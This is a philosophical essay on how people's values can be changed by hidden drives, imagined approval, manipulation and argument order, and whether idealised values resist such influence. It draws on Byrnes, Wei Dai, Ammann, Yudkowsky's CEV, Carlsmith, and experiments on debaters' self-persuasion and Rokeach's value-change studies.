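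The theory also explains why people rarely guard their values as Gandhi does. Imagined approval gives someone no particular reason to keep a desire. If the people they admire think that open-minded adults outgrow their early opinions, they will want to outgrow theirs. Byrnes adds that people accept a change in their values only if it seems good by their current standards, and that most people regard growth as good and brainwashing as bad. But those standards can also change. Newcomers to a movement whose members were admired for "waking up" could become proud of the process that was changing them.

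Byrnes qualifies this conclusion. Other drives can give people a reason to preserve their desires. Approval can also mildly lock in a value, because someone proud of being honest will come to admire honest people, and imagining their approval then makes that person prouder of being honest. A person who wants to impress a real individual next year also has reason to keep wanting that until then. Byrnes therefore claims only that this source of endorsement produces little pressure to protect values.

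### Changing the audience

An optimiser could try to change someone's endorsed values by starting with the people they admire. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes imagines that Alex admires Hugh, who loves honesty. Alex could probably win Hugh's praise with a clever lie. But as soon as he considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, and the plan feels bad. This gives Alex a motive not to lie, though he may still do so if something else matters more to him.

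This protects Hugh from Alex, but it leaves Alex vulnerable to anyone who can replace Hugh. One reader of the 2025 post reported deliberately replacing the vague person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose. They said they had been pathologically selfless and now felt proud of doing things for their own benefit, which they had almost never felt before. But the deaths of people they loved now barely affected them, which they hadn't intended, and they called the result a mess. If the report is accurate, the values this person endorsed depended heavily on whose approval they imagined, and that could be changed without any new argument or evidence.

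Another reader worried that an imagined audience's approval could drift away from what is actually good with nothing to correct it, since a cartoon character can't object the way a real friend can. Byrnes is unsure whether people's pride in their virtues can last without real contact. He notes that people with unchecked power often go wrong, but cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades, as someone who stayed sane and humble. This suggests another explanation for why Wei Dai's reformer stops caring about helping people after winning office. The reformer may have exchanged critical friends for flatterers.

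Byrnes's theory also makes it harder to test whether the unconscious plans or relies on a cruder mechanism. If imagined praise is rewarding, a simple innate drive could give someone a passion for a new field before anybody had praised them for it, something only a planner had seemed able to do. The number theorist would only need to picture how a reformer's life would look to people they admired.

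### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes hypothesises that the circuit behind Approval Reward lies in a small number of cell groups in the hypothalamus, but nobody has observed those cell groups doing what he proposes. It is well established that people care about approval. Byrnes makes the much stronger claim that approval is the main source of the desires people endorse, and he supports it mostly with everyday examples.

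His readers questioned how far approval explains those examples. Byrnes had argued that someone saving for a car already enjoys feeling proud of the plan, so they aren't simply suffering now for a later benefit. A reader called shuming hu 1 replied that making progress towards a goal can feel good whether or not anyone would approve. The reader's ageing parents had taken up exercise partly for their child's approval, but also because they now judged it worthwhile. Byrnes agreed that people act for many other reasons, and said that a hungry person will make a plan to get food even if they are embarrassed by it.

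A second reader complained that the concept has no clear limits and asked what it predicts that its rivals do not. This is a serious problem because, if someone endorses an unpopular value, a defender of the concept can always suppose that the person is imagining a different audience, such as a historical figure or a film character.

People with little or no Approval Reward would provide a better test, and Byrnes thinks sociopaths are such people. If he is right, they should rarely feel torn between what they want and what they want to want. When a reader asked about sociopaths' reflective desires, he first answered that he didn't know. He later wrote that at least some sociopaths seem to lack a firm sense of self, which would fit his theory. But he learned this after proposing the theory, and a weak sense of self could have other causes.

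Another suggestion was that people might learn to seek approval because it is a sensible policy in an unpredictable world. A diner who tips in a restaurant they will never revisit may be keeping up a habit that usually benefits them. Byrnes replied that concern for approval appears too early and too reliably to be learned this way, and that people still care about admiration when they know they will gain nothing from it. The disagreement matters little for the question of manipulation, because a learned concern for approval could shape reflection in much the same way as an innate one.

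Group membership might also affect values through people's expectations. *Tribal value acquisition*, a philosophy paper on how people absorb their groups' values, points to evidence that beliefs and expectations can strongly affect how good or bad things feel. It cites an analysis in which placebos improved symptoms of depression by 40% or more. If expectations can change feelings this much, a person who believes that their group finds something wonderful may come to enjoy it directly, without picturing anyone's approval.

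Byrnes has also narrowed his claim. He now distinguishes between people who take up an interest because they admire someone who has it and people who like the thing first. For example, one person becomes a proud wine connoisseur because their friends are, while another loves wine, comes to admire people who know about it, and then feels proud of resembling them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says that prestige-seeking is a real motive but explains less than Wei Dai and others think.

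In a discussion of the post about Alex and Hugh, a reader asked whether the cleverest people choose mathematics because others can easily judge their work. Byrnes thought that admiration was part of the answer, but that great mathematicians must also enjoy thinking about mathematics all day. One of his children, at about eight, would interrupt a dinner conversation about politics to share an exciting discovery about perfect squares. A child like that may grow up to endorse a love of mathematics that no status drive created, even if imagined approval later strengthens it. Byrnes's original explanation would better fit the same person's sudden conversion to politics.

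### Finding out that a desire has a dubious cause

Suppose the number theorist reads this and comes to suspect that a drive for approval caused their interest in politics. They then have to decide whether to trust that interest less. The philosopher Adam Elga discussed such cases in a talk that Pigliucci (2013) reports in *The problem with suspiciously formed desires*. In one, a person tires of their old friends and then realises that the change began when they started taking antidepressants.

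Elga's surprising answer is that a suspicious cause doesn't matter in itself. It gives someone a reason to reconsider a desire only if it does one of three things:

- It is evidence against a belief that the desire depends on. If an assassin has made you want to drink whatever water is on your desk, the water is probably poisoned.
- It is evidence that the desire conflicts with what you really prefer. You normally like ordinary coffee, but today you asked for decaf because of an attractive picture on the cup.
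- It reveals a conflict between two real preferences, which you should settle in favour of the other one. A jealous acquaintance talks you into buying a flashy outfit. You do like flashy outfits, but you care much more about not looking silly in front of your friends.

Elga says people distrust desires with suspicious causes because such causes often come with one of these problems. Pigliucci compares this to ignoring an argument because of who made it, which is a mistake in logic but often a sensible way to save time. He also points out that every preference has a cause. His taste for symphonies over atonal music may come from what he heard as a child, and he sees no reason to give it up on that account. Likewise, the antidepressants may have helped the person see their old friends more clearly.

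Learning what caused a conviction can greatly change how confident a person should be in it. Suppose the number theorist once thought there was a 30% chance that politics would be a better use of their life, and then became convinced that it would be. If such a conviction is four times as likely to arise when it is true as when it is false, the chance rises to about 63%. But if they learn that a drive for approval would have convinced them either way, the conviction is no evidence, and they should go back to 30%.

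A terminal value doesn't have to rest on a belief of this kind, and a thorough manipulator can remove the grounds for doubt that a crude one leaves. Beth is the extreme case, because the brainwashers erased the values that competed with her new ones, so she has no older preference for the new ones to conflict with. She might still care about not being manipulated, which could give her a reason to reconsider. But if the dean removed that preference too, she has no reason under Elga's criteria to change anything, even after reading the dean's files.

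How much people should worry that their values have a dubious cause depends partly on whether values can be mistaken. Beth believed that she had finally come to appreciate the worth of philosophical work, and the files are strong evidence against that explanation of her new values. If people's desires are normally evidence of what is worth wanting, she has lost her evidence that her new life is better than the old one. Her one way out is if there is no fact about what is worth wanting, because then she has learned only where her desires came from.

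### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that people's values really do change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those values. Ammann tries to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes only by how they happen, without deciding whether the new values are better. A person judges by different standards after the change, so it is unclear which standards we should use to assess the outcome.

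Three people who come to love jazz illustrate this. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it. Within a few weeks, they are obsessed.

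Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how far people direct the change themselves, and in whether they can slow it, stop it or turn back. Daniel could have stopped at any time, but the cult took that ability away from Elsa, even if she went to the first meetings freely. Finley's case is in between, because the system was built to serve a company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive watching, but it did not coerce anyone.

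This is more useful than asking people whether they endorse their new values, since Elsa may well endorse hers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, shows how hard it is to avoid relying on endorsement in practice. When classifying conversations, it counts a change of view as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the chatbot's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. These are sensible signs to look for in a transcript, but Beth would also sincerely say that her new values were authentically hers.

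Ammann's test gives a less clear answer about hidden optimisers that work slowly. The guest at the recruiter's meetings seems to be in control because they can leave on any evening. But they can only correct a change they know about, and by the time they notice it they may not want to correct it. If ignorance makes a change illegitimate, then the number theorist's change was illegitimate. On Byrnes's theory, most of the changes people go through when they make new friends would be illegitimate too, because people rarely notice imagined approval influencing them.

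One reader of Ammann's work was comfortable with such changes. The reader said that people take on the values of each group they join, and usually come to hold them sincerely because pretence does badly under scrutiny. Another reader thought that employers instil much of the desire for career success. Ammann agreed that nobody can escape the ideas of the people around them, and hoped only for processes that sometimes help us see past those ideas. Ammann also presents self-direction as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, the cases that trouble Mele and Christman.

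The test also rules out some changes that people might welcome. By Ammann's standard, pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful would be illegitimate unless people could back out. A reader suggested that an irreversible change could be acceptable if the person would approve of it both now and after learning much more, just as someone might agree to cross a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Ammann replied that a person may have several possible better-informed selves, with different values, and that we don't know what any of them would accept.

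## Whether idealised values lie beyond a manipulator's reach

Some philosophers give better-informed selves much more authority than Ammann does. They hold that what is good for a person, or what the person really values, is whatever they would want if they knew more and reasoned better. If these idealised values are the ones that count, a hidden optimiser may do less harm than it seems. The dean changed what Beth wants, but a Beth who knew more and reasoned better might still want the varied life she had before. In that case, the brainwashing didn't change what she really values, on this view, even though it changed what she currently wants.

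The usual argument for looking past actual wants is that people can be wrong about what they would be getting. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be miserable. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it and yet love it at first bite.

### What the improvement consists of

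The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a fairly modest improvement, which he called cognitive psychotherapy (discussed in Loeb 1995, *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*). The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at times when they could affect a desire. A smoker might picture a diseased lung whenever they reach for a cigarette. For Brandt, a desire is rational if and only if it would survive this treatment.

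Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt uses only established facts, whereas Peter Railton asks for full information. Railton also differs in treating the informed self as an adviser, and Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why with an example. An uneducated labourer would, if fully informed, have learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. This informed self would want a hard problem to work on, which would be no use to the labourer. For Railton, what is good for the labourer is therefore what the informed self would want the labourer to want, given complete knowledge of the labourer's situation and no errors of reasoning.

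The most ambitious version comes from work on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful machine should predict what humanity would want after several improvements, and act where people's improved wishes agree:

- People would know more. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and if he knew that, he would ask for box B.
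- They would think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way if they had another week to think.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were.
- They would have grown up further together, so the prediction would include what people learn from one another.

The third improvement matters most for manipulation. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up that reason. He also thinks hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred get what he really wants would not include killing Steve.

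### Safe by definition or safe in practice

We could define the improvement as undoing everything that manipulators have done to a person. No manipulator could then change anyone's idealised values, but only because of how we defined them. To find out what those values are, we would already need to know which influences were manipulation and what the person would have wanted without them.

Undoing every change could also have strange results. In Wei Dai's model, the unconscious part gave the number theorist their love of mathematics and their horror of the pleasure machine, as well as their later passion for politics. In the earlier numerical example, undoing only the latest change brings back the love of mathematics. Undoing all of them leaves mathematics and politics at 3 points each and the machine at 10, so the number theorist would choose a life of electrical stimulation. Few people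 would regard that as a return to their real values.

Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky instead describe procedures that start from the person as they are now. These procedures protect well against lies. The deceived donor goes back to supporting the clinic after learning the true figures. But the altered donor already knew the figures and chose the gala for the status, so more information about the two charities gives them no reason to change their mind. By Brandt's definition, a desire is rational if no fact can dislodge it, however the person came to have it.

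Status might still start to seem less important to the altered donor if they kept vividly picturing the three extra children the clinic would help. But they could picture the applause at the gala just as accurately, and that might make status seem more important. Both pictures are true, so we can't use accuracy alone to decide how long they should spend on each.

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that wants create value should idealise those wants. As Sobel reports it, Enoch compares wants to a watch. We charge a watch's battery so that it matches the correct time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and we would have no reason to charge it. Enoch concludes that people who idealise wants are treating them as a guide to values that exist independently of them.

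Sobel replies that the purpose of information is to show people what each option is really like. Someone who wants to know which ice cream they like best should clean their palate between flavours and try them in different orders, even though only their own taste makes one flavour their favourite. This is a good answer to Enoch, but it also shows that the procedure can do little about an altered taste. If a manipulator had made someone like liquorice best, that person would still prefer it after a perfect tasting session.

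Yudkowsky's procedure goes further because it uses people's wishes about themselves as well as facts. It removes Fred's hatred because Fred wants to be free of it. But if a manipulator had also made Fred proud of hating his enemies, the procedure might make him a more committed hater. If Byrnes is right that such wishes come largely from imagined approval, a manipulator might only need to change whom Fred admires.

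Yudkowsky's proposal provides some protection because the machine would act on wishes that many people strongly share. A hatred that someone had planted in Fred alone would therefore have little influence. This protects the world from Fred's altered values, but doesn't show that Fred has kept his old ones. It also fails when the same influence affects everyone, as an inherited drive for status might, because wishes with the same hidden source may well agree.

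### Whether a person should listen to their improved self

A larger improvement might remove values that a smaller one leaves in place. An adviser with far more experience and sympathy than Beth might see that her new life is too narrow, even though she sees nothing wrong with it. But the more the adviser differs from Beth, the less reason she has to care what the adviser wants.

This is the first of two objections in Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Much of the appeal of these theories, as Loeb says, is that they make a person's good depend on something in that person. Rosati argues that full information can break this link. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. To understand how this feels to the friends, the adviser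 must be able to sympathise with them. The actual person may lack that sympathy, and may be no more moved by the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by those of an imaginary self who loves it.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motivations. An unsympathetic person who would like to be kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser. This helps with Fred, whose ideals condemn his hatred, but not with Beth, because the brainwashers replaced her ideals along with everything else.

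Rosati's second objection is that nobody could be the adviser. The adviser would have to compare, for example, a life of close attention to other people with a life of not noticing them, and each life would make the adviser a different sort of person. To appreciate both fully, the adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that they would have no settled character of their own on which to base a preference.

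Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also calls the approach unworkable. Suppose the adviser must compare a hermit's life with a politician's by living each in turn. If the adviser remembers politics while living as a hermit, they won't experience that life as a hermit who has never known anything else would. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, both trials are fair, but they produce two verdicts from two people with different outlooks. Someone still has to weigh the verdicts, perhaps by standards that belong to only one of the lives.

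Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin also suggests requiring less of the adviser, such as knowing everything the person is capable of knowing. Murphy would drop the requirement of extra information and rely on what people actually want. These changes make the theory easier to believe, but they weaken it as a defence against manipulation. An adviser who is only slightly better informed than Beth will be more like her, and so is more likely to share the values the dean gave her.

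Railton's adviser also needs standards for giving advice. Shemmer points out that an informed self who loves leisure might want the actual person to work hard, perhaps out of ill will. We can't just require the adviser to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory is supposed to explain what that is.

Shemmer then considers an informed self who converts to a religion. The facts allow the conversion but don't require it, and afterwards the convert wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer thinks the informed self should recommend only what they could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. That would stop them from passing on a conversion that happened to occur during idealisation. It gives less protection to someone whose values a recruiter has already changed, because they may now trust the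 recruiter's friends. Shemmer also argues that what remains after such restrictions no longer matches what most people mean by a person's good.

### Different procedures and different answers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has leaned towards defining values by idealisation, doubts that it gives a single answer. He thinks human values are too tangled up with beliefs and habits of thought for us to improve a person's knowledge and leave their values alone, as we could if people had a utility function stored in their heads. On the idealising view, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so they depend heavily on which procedure we choose.

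Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on them. Whether the altruist's idealised values are selfish or generous may depend on whether becoming fully informed includes reading the novel. The altruist would probably call the novel's effect brainwashing before reading it, but would call it insight afterwards.

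One test for brainwashing is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could have talked the altruist into anything looks like a manipulator. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and hardly anyone wants to remove such attachments. The novel wouldn't count as brainwashing under this test anyway, because it works only by making the case for egoism.

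The order in which a person hears arguments could matter too. Suppose the number theorist starts with their concern split equally between politics and mathematics, then hears a powerful, error-free case for each. The table shows how much of their concern ends up on politics if each case moves them halfway towards its side. The last column assumes that a case moves them only if they already give its side at least half their concern.

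| Order | Every case moves them | Only a case for a side they already favour, or favour equally, moves them |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, then mathematics | 37.5% | 75% |
| Mathematics, then politics | 62.5% | 25% |

In the middle column, the case they hear last has more influence, while in the last column, the case they hear first wins. Repeating the arguments doesn't remove this effect of order. Their concern for politics would end up swinging between one third and two thirds in the middle column, and in the last column they would become more and more devoted to whichever side they had heard first.

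The order in which someone encounters evidence needn't affect their final beliefs. If one piece of evidence triples the odds that a claim is true and another halves them, a careful reasoner will end up with odds 1.5 times as high in either order. Changes in values need not follow any such rule, so a manipulator who controlled only the order of the arguments could choose the number theorist's idealised values without lying.

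We could average the results of both orders, which gives 50% in each column, or accept only what every order supports. Yudkowsky is cautious in a similar way. He wants positive instructions to lose more force than warnings when the improved wishes are unpredictable, which he calls "spread", or hard to explain to the present person, which he calls "distance". If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand, that would be a reason not to let people destroy cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill our lives with them.

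Someone still has to choose these rules. Carlsmith considers letting people use whatever procedure they now prefer, but their preferences about procedures may conflict, and a manipulator may have shaped them. If we ask which procedure the improved person would prefer, we must already know how to improve them. It also isn't enough that the person a procedure produces approves of it. Brainwashing could pass that test, since Beth regards her change as a late appreciation of philosophy.

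Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He would be content with any of them that gave people a good world to live in. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a later post about what machines should learn to value, says it is very hard to be sure that his procedure settles on any result, let alone a unique one.

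Reasonable procedures could still agree about a lot. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible version of a person would want to spend their life eating bricks. Nearly every version of the deceived donor would choose the clinic, and nearly every version of Fred would spare Steve. Idealisation is therefore a useful check on influences that depend on a false belief or conflict with the person's other values. It is much less reliable when the person's other values support the value in question, as Beth's do.

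### Telling the number theorist about the drive

As part of the improvement, the number theorist would learn that an unconscious drive for status had caused their interest in politics. A reader of *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* asked what would happen if someone told the conscious part about the unconscious part and then asked the conscious part what to do, and Wei Dai did not know.

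As in Elga's cases, the news could weaken the interest if the interest depends on a belief, but it contradicts nothing if the number theorist now wants to do politics for its own sake. Their response will depend on what else they value. Someone who despises status-seeking may want to get rid of the interest, much as Fred wants to get rid of his hatred, while someone who thinks that most interests begin this way may carry on happily.

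The first response may be less independent of the drive than it looks. People admire those who don't seem to care about status, so a drive for status could give someone a sincere contempt for status-seeking. The number theorist would then be using one product of the drive to judge another.

Some people's values may also depend so heavily on their mistakes that little would remain if those were corrected. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, one reader described a man who had built his identity around an elaborate delusion about time, and doubted that there was any principled way to work out what he would want without it. Another reader thought that this was the wrong place to look for a separation between beliefs and desires, and that a simple method of improvement might produce a clear answer even from a mind that mixes the two.

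Any method must also specify whether the unconscious part keeps working during the improvement. If it does, the number theorist's values will keep changing to suit their circumstances, including the ones we imagine for them. After a thousand years of reflection among people who admire poets, the number theorist might become a poet. If we stop the unconscious part first, the result will depend on when we stop it.

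One reader illustrated the danger of fixing a person's values too early with a boy who loves sweets and video games and thinks girls are icky. If we gave his present values permanent control, he would never grow up, so the reader wanted the unconscious part to keep changing them until he was mature. Another reader was glad to have outgrown such values, but said the changes were a disaster, "tantamount to death", for the person they had been 15 years earlier. An adult's approval of growing up can't settle this disagreement, because the adult judges by the values that growing up produced.

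### Whose values to improve

In his post, Wei Dai asks whether anyone trying to extract a person's values should extract those of the whole person, those of the conscious part alone, or a compromise between the conscious and unconscious parts. On the whole-person reading, the unconscious part's aims are the person's only true terminal values.

The earlier numbers show when this choice matters. Suppose politics has become the better route to status by age 49, but the unconscious part doesn't change the number theorist's interests until age 50. Each cell in the table gives the better career and its score against the other. The compromise adds the two parts' scores.

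| | Age 25 | Age 49 | Age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole person | Mathematics, 8 to 4 | Politics, 7 to 2 | Politics, 7 to 2 |
| Conscious part alone | Mathematics, 8 to 3 | Mathematics, 8 to 3 | Politics, 8 to 3 |
| Equal compromise | Mathematics, 16 to 7 | Tie, 10 to 10 | Politics, 15 to 5 |

All three approaches agree when the unconscious part has just adjusted the conscious one, and disagree while it is catching up. The tie at 49 also depends on weighting the two parts' points equally. If we doubled the conscious part's scores, mathematics would win by 18 to 13, and we can't tell from the model which scale is right.

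The choice also determines whether the unconscious drive counts as a threat. If the true values are those of the whole person, the drive can't corrupt them, because they are its own aims and it is only finding new ways to satisfy them. If the true values are those of the conscious part, the drive is a manipulator, and improving the conscious part's knowledge doesn't remove the values the drive has already installed.

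Alexander sided with the conscious part because it can reason, has moral views and has experiences. Hanson and others objected that he had given too little reason to ignore the unconscious part, and Hanson wanted a fair compromise between the two. Alexander later replied that compromise makes sense only with something that has preferences, which is why nobody negotiates with a tornado, even though tornadoes destroy towns.

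Alexander's example is a dieter with a cookie in front of them. They feel an urge to eat it, but if the cookie were out of sight, they would feel no urge to press a button that put one in their stomach. They would happily press a button that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him an astronaut and refuse to press a button that removed the ambition. Alexander concludes that the ambition is a real preference and the urge is only a tendency.

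The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit every unconscious want. One reader said that someone who craves heroin will invent new ways of getting it. Another reader hated procrastinating but avoided trying cures for fear they would work. Alexander admitted that his model was too simple. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his earlier account, in which the unconscious part weighs whether a donation is worth its cost. If the unconscious part plans like that, it seems to have preferences. If it doesn't, there is less reason to ask for a compromise with it, but also less reason to believe in a master that chooses people's values skilfully.

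In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Hanson argued for compromise on mostly practical grounds. The unconscious part changes the conscious part's values slowly and imprecisely, and the conscious part suffers because it can't foresee the changes. Both would gain if the conscious part's values were closer to the unconscious part's aims, since those values would need changing less often. A number theorist who openly wanted some recognition might change fields without a crisis. Hanson said the drawback is that a difference between the two parts' values often helps to win other people over, so less conflict inside the person could make them more honest to their own disadvantage.

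This compromise would make a person's values steadier, which partly answers Wei Dai's worry that the conscious part's values depend on when one looks. But it would do so by moving those values closer to the hidden optimiser's aims. Someone who wants to protect the love of mathematics from the drive for status would see that as a partial surrender.

Wei Dai accepted that the conscious and unconscious parts of the mind have reasons to get along from day to day, but asked what the conscious part would owe the unconscious part if it could take over completely, for example by changing itself. Hanson found it hard to imagine a takeover without a complete redesign of the human mind, because neither part can function without the other. He added that it was hard to form reliable opinions about such a redesign, because there were so many possibilities that he hardly knew where to begin.

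## What experiments show about changed values

Experimenters can try to influence a randomly chosen group of people and compare them with a group they leave alone. If the two groups then differ, the influence caused the difference. Anecdotes can't establish this. But it is still unclear what changed, because people who answer a question about values differently may have a new terminal value, a new belief, or a better idea of what the experimenter wants to hear.

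### Debaters who persuade themselves

Debating competitions give people a reason to change their minds that is unrelated to the merits of the case. The organisers assign each team to a side at random, and the debaters have 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, on 19 different motions. Because the assignment was random, any difference in opinion between the sides must have come from having to argue for them.

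One motion regretted the European Union's freedom of movement. For motions like this, the survey asked three kinds of question:

- How likely is some fact that would help one side, such as that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's open-border area?
- How likely is it that the teams proposing the motion will win most of the debates in the other rooms?
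- How would you divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, here a campaign for free movement? There were nine possible splits, and some of the choices led to real donations.

Debaters could win a prize for accuracy on the first two questions. A debater who gave a statement a probability of *r* won the prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if it was true and 1 − r² if it was false. Someone who thought a statement 60% likely would win 76% of the time by saying so, but only 67% of the time by claiming to be 90% sure. Exaggerating therefore cost the debaters money on average, so they probably believed their answers.

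| Gap between the two sides | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation to the favoured cause | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

The first two gaps are clear. The donation gap before the debate could easily be due to chance, and the later one, though statistically significant, is only a fifth of a step on a scale with eight steps. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version that covered only the first two competitions, reported that debaters became more willing to donate to causes on their own side. In the later two competitions, which took place online, this effect was missing before the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the online debaters rushed the charity question, the last and most complicated one. That may be right, but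 the evidence on donations is still much weaker than the evidence on beliefs.

Even a large shift in donations would not show that the debaters' terminal values had changed, because they, like the deceived donor, may only have changed their minds about how much good the money would do. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed to correct the debaters' beliefs and then let them divide the money again.

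The debaters' beliefs most likely changed because they thought of more arguments for their own side and treated those arguments as a fair sample. Someone who does this will overrate their case even if no part of their mind is trying to mislead them. Before the online debates, 57% of the arguments that debaters could think of supported their own side, and hearing the other side for an hour only reduced the share to 54.5%. Offering a prize of €50 instead of €5 did not clearly reduce the bias. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs but just as much in their confidence. The adjudicators at the online competitions predicted the bias and even overestimated its effect on factual beliefs, so people can know about this kind of influence and still be affected by it.

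When Schwardmann and colleagues repeated the questions the next day at the online competitions, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large. They did not follow the debaters any further or recheck the donations.

Some older laboratory studies come closer to measuring values because they asked people what was fair. In one, 160 participants argued a fictitious court case, and those on one side put the fair settlement about $17,700 higher than those on the other. But both sides may have had the same standard of fairness and read the evidence differently. In a further experiment, pairs of participants disagreed more about the fair settlement if they learned their side before reading the evidence than if they learned it afterwards. This supports the explanation that they read the evidence differently, because the order should have mattered much less if the role had changed their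 standard of fairness directly. A replication found about half the original effect.

### Confidence that helps to persuade

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether having a reason to persuade others changes what people believe about themselves, as the theory of self-deception predicts. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", played by other participants, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group of four, and was paid for accuracy.

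Those who expected to persuade someone gave an average of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the rest. This difference is no longer significant if we leave out one very unconfident person in the comparison group, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

The confidence also led employers to rate candidates more highly. Before the interviews, each candidate saw a coloured ball that gave a hint about their performance, but the hint was wrong a quarter of the time, so some candidates were more confident than others by luck. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the employers' estimate by about a third of a point. Only part of this came from what the candidates said, and employers seemed to respond to their manner as well.

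Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), a group that includes von Hippel, found the same pattern in a separate experiment. People who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance, sought information in a way that brought flattering feedback, and became more persuasive as a result. The overestimate was small, about two-thirds of a question on a 31-question test.

These experiments give the theory of self-deception good support over the few minutes each one lasted. They do not support Wei Dai's further claim that the unconscious part rewrites terminal values. The candidates wanted the €15 before and after their confidence rose, and nothing suggests they came to want anything new. To test this claim in the same way, an experimenter would have to give people a hidden social advantage for caring about something, then check whether they cared about it after the advantage was gone.

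### Rokeach's self-confrontation method

The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change values themselves. From 1966 he and his colleagues at Michigan State University studied what happens when people become aware of inconsistencies in their own values. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes the main procedure, which took a single session:

1. Students ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality, wisdom and a comfortable life, in order of importance to themselves. They then guessed how other students at the university would rank them.
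2. They saw the real order for 298 students, which had freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that students in general were much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's.
3. They said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they had taken part in it.
4. They saw a second table, in which activists ranked equality fifth and opponents of civil rights ranked it seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that the opponents cared a great deal about their own freedom and were indifferent to everyone else's.
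5. They compared these tables with their own rankings and said which of those rankings they were satisfied with.

Students in the control group only ranked their values. The table shows how many places each value rose on average. At the last test, 176 students remained in the treated group and 147 in the control group.

| | Treated students | Control students |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, after 3 weeks | 1.91 | 0.68 |
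| Equality, after 15 to 17 months | 2.68 | 0.32 |
| Freedom, after 3 weeks | 1.48 | 0.20 |
| Freedom, after 15 to 17 months | 1.59 | 0.22 |

Few experiments on values have found an effect that lasted so long. Rokeach also observed some of the students' behaviour outside the experiment for up to 21 months. McLellan reports that treated students were significantly more likely than the others to do things connected with equality, such as joining the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. A student who had only learned which answer the experimenter liked would have had little reason to join such a group.

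It is less clear that the students' terminal values changed in the sense used here. Rokeach called equality a terminal value because it is a desirable state of the world, as opposed to a way of behaving, such as being honest or polite. But a student can want such a state as a means to something else. A student who came to think that inequality causes riots might rank equality higher for the sake of a world at peace, which is also on the list. A ranking also shows only relative importance, so equality could have moved up only because a student stopped caring about a comfortable life.

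### Why the students changed

Rokeach's explanation is that students think of themselves as fair and democratic, so when they discover that they have ranked equality low, they become dissatisfied with themselves and rank it higher. McLellan tested which parts of the procedure were needed to produce this change. He measured the values of 300 students, gave each of them one of four versions of the treatment or a control task three weeks later, and measured their values again four weeks after that. The versions that left out either the other students' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation produced no significant change in how much students valued equality or freedom.

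McLellan concluded that it is hard to create even the appearance of a change in values by suggestion alone. If the students had only wanted to please him, they should have been able to work out how from his interpretation. But his result also fits a different explanation from Rokeach's. According to the interpretation, people who rank equality low are selfish, and the other students' rankings make this accusation look like a research finding. The students may have responded to the accusation rather than to any inconsistency in their own minds.

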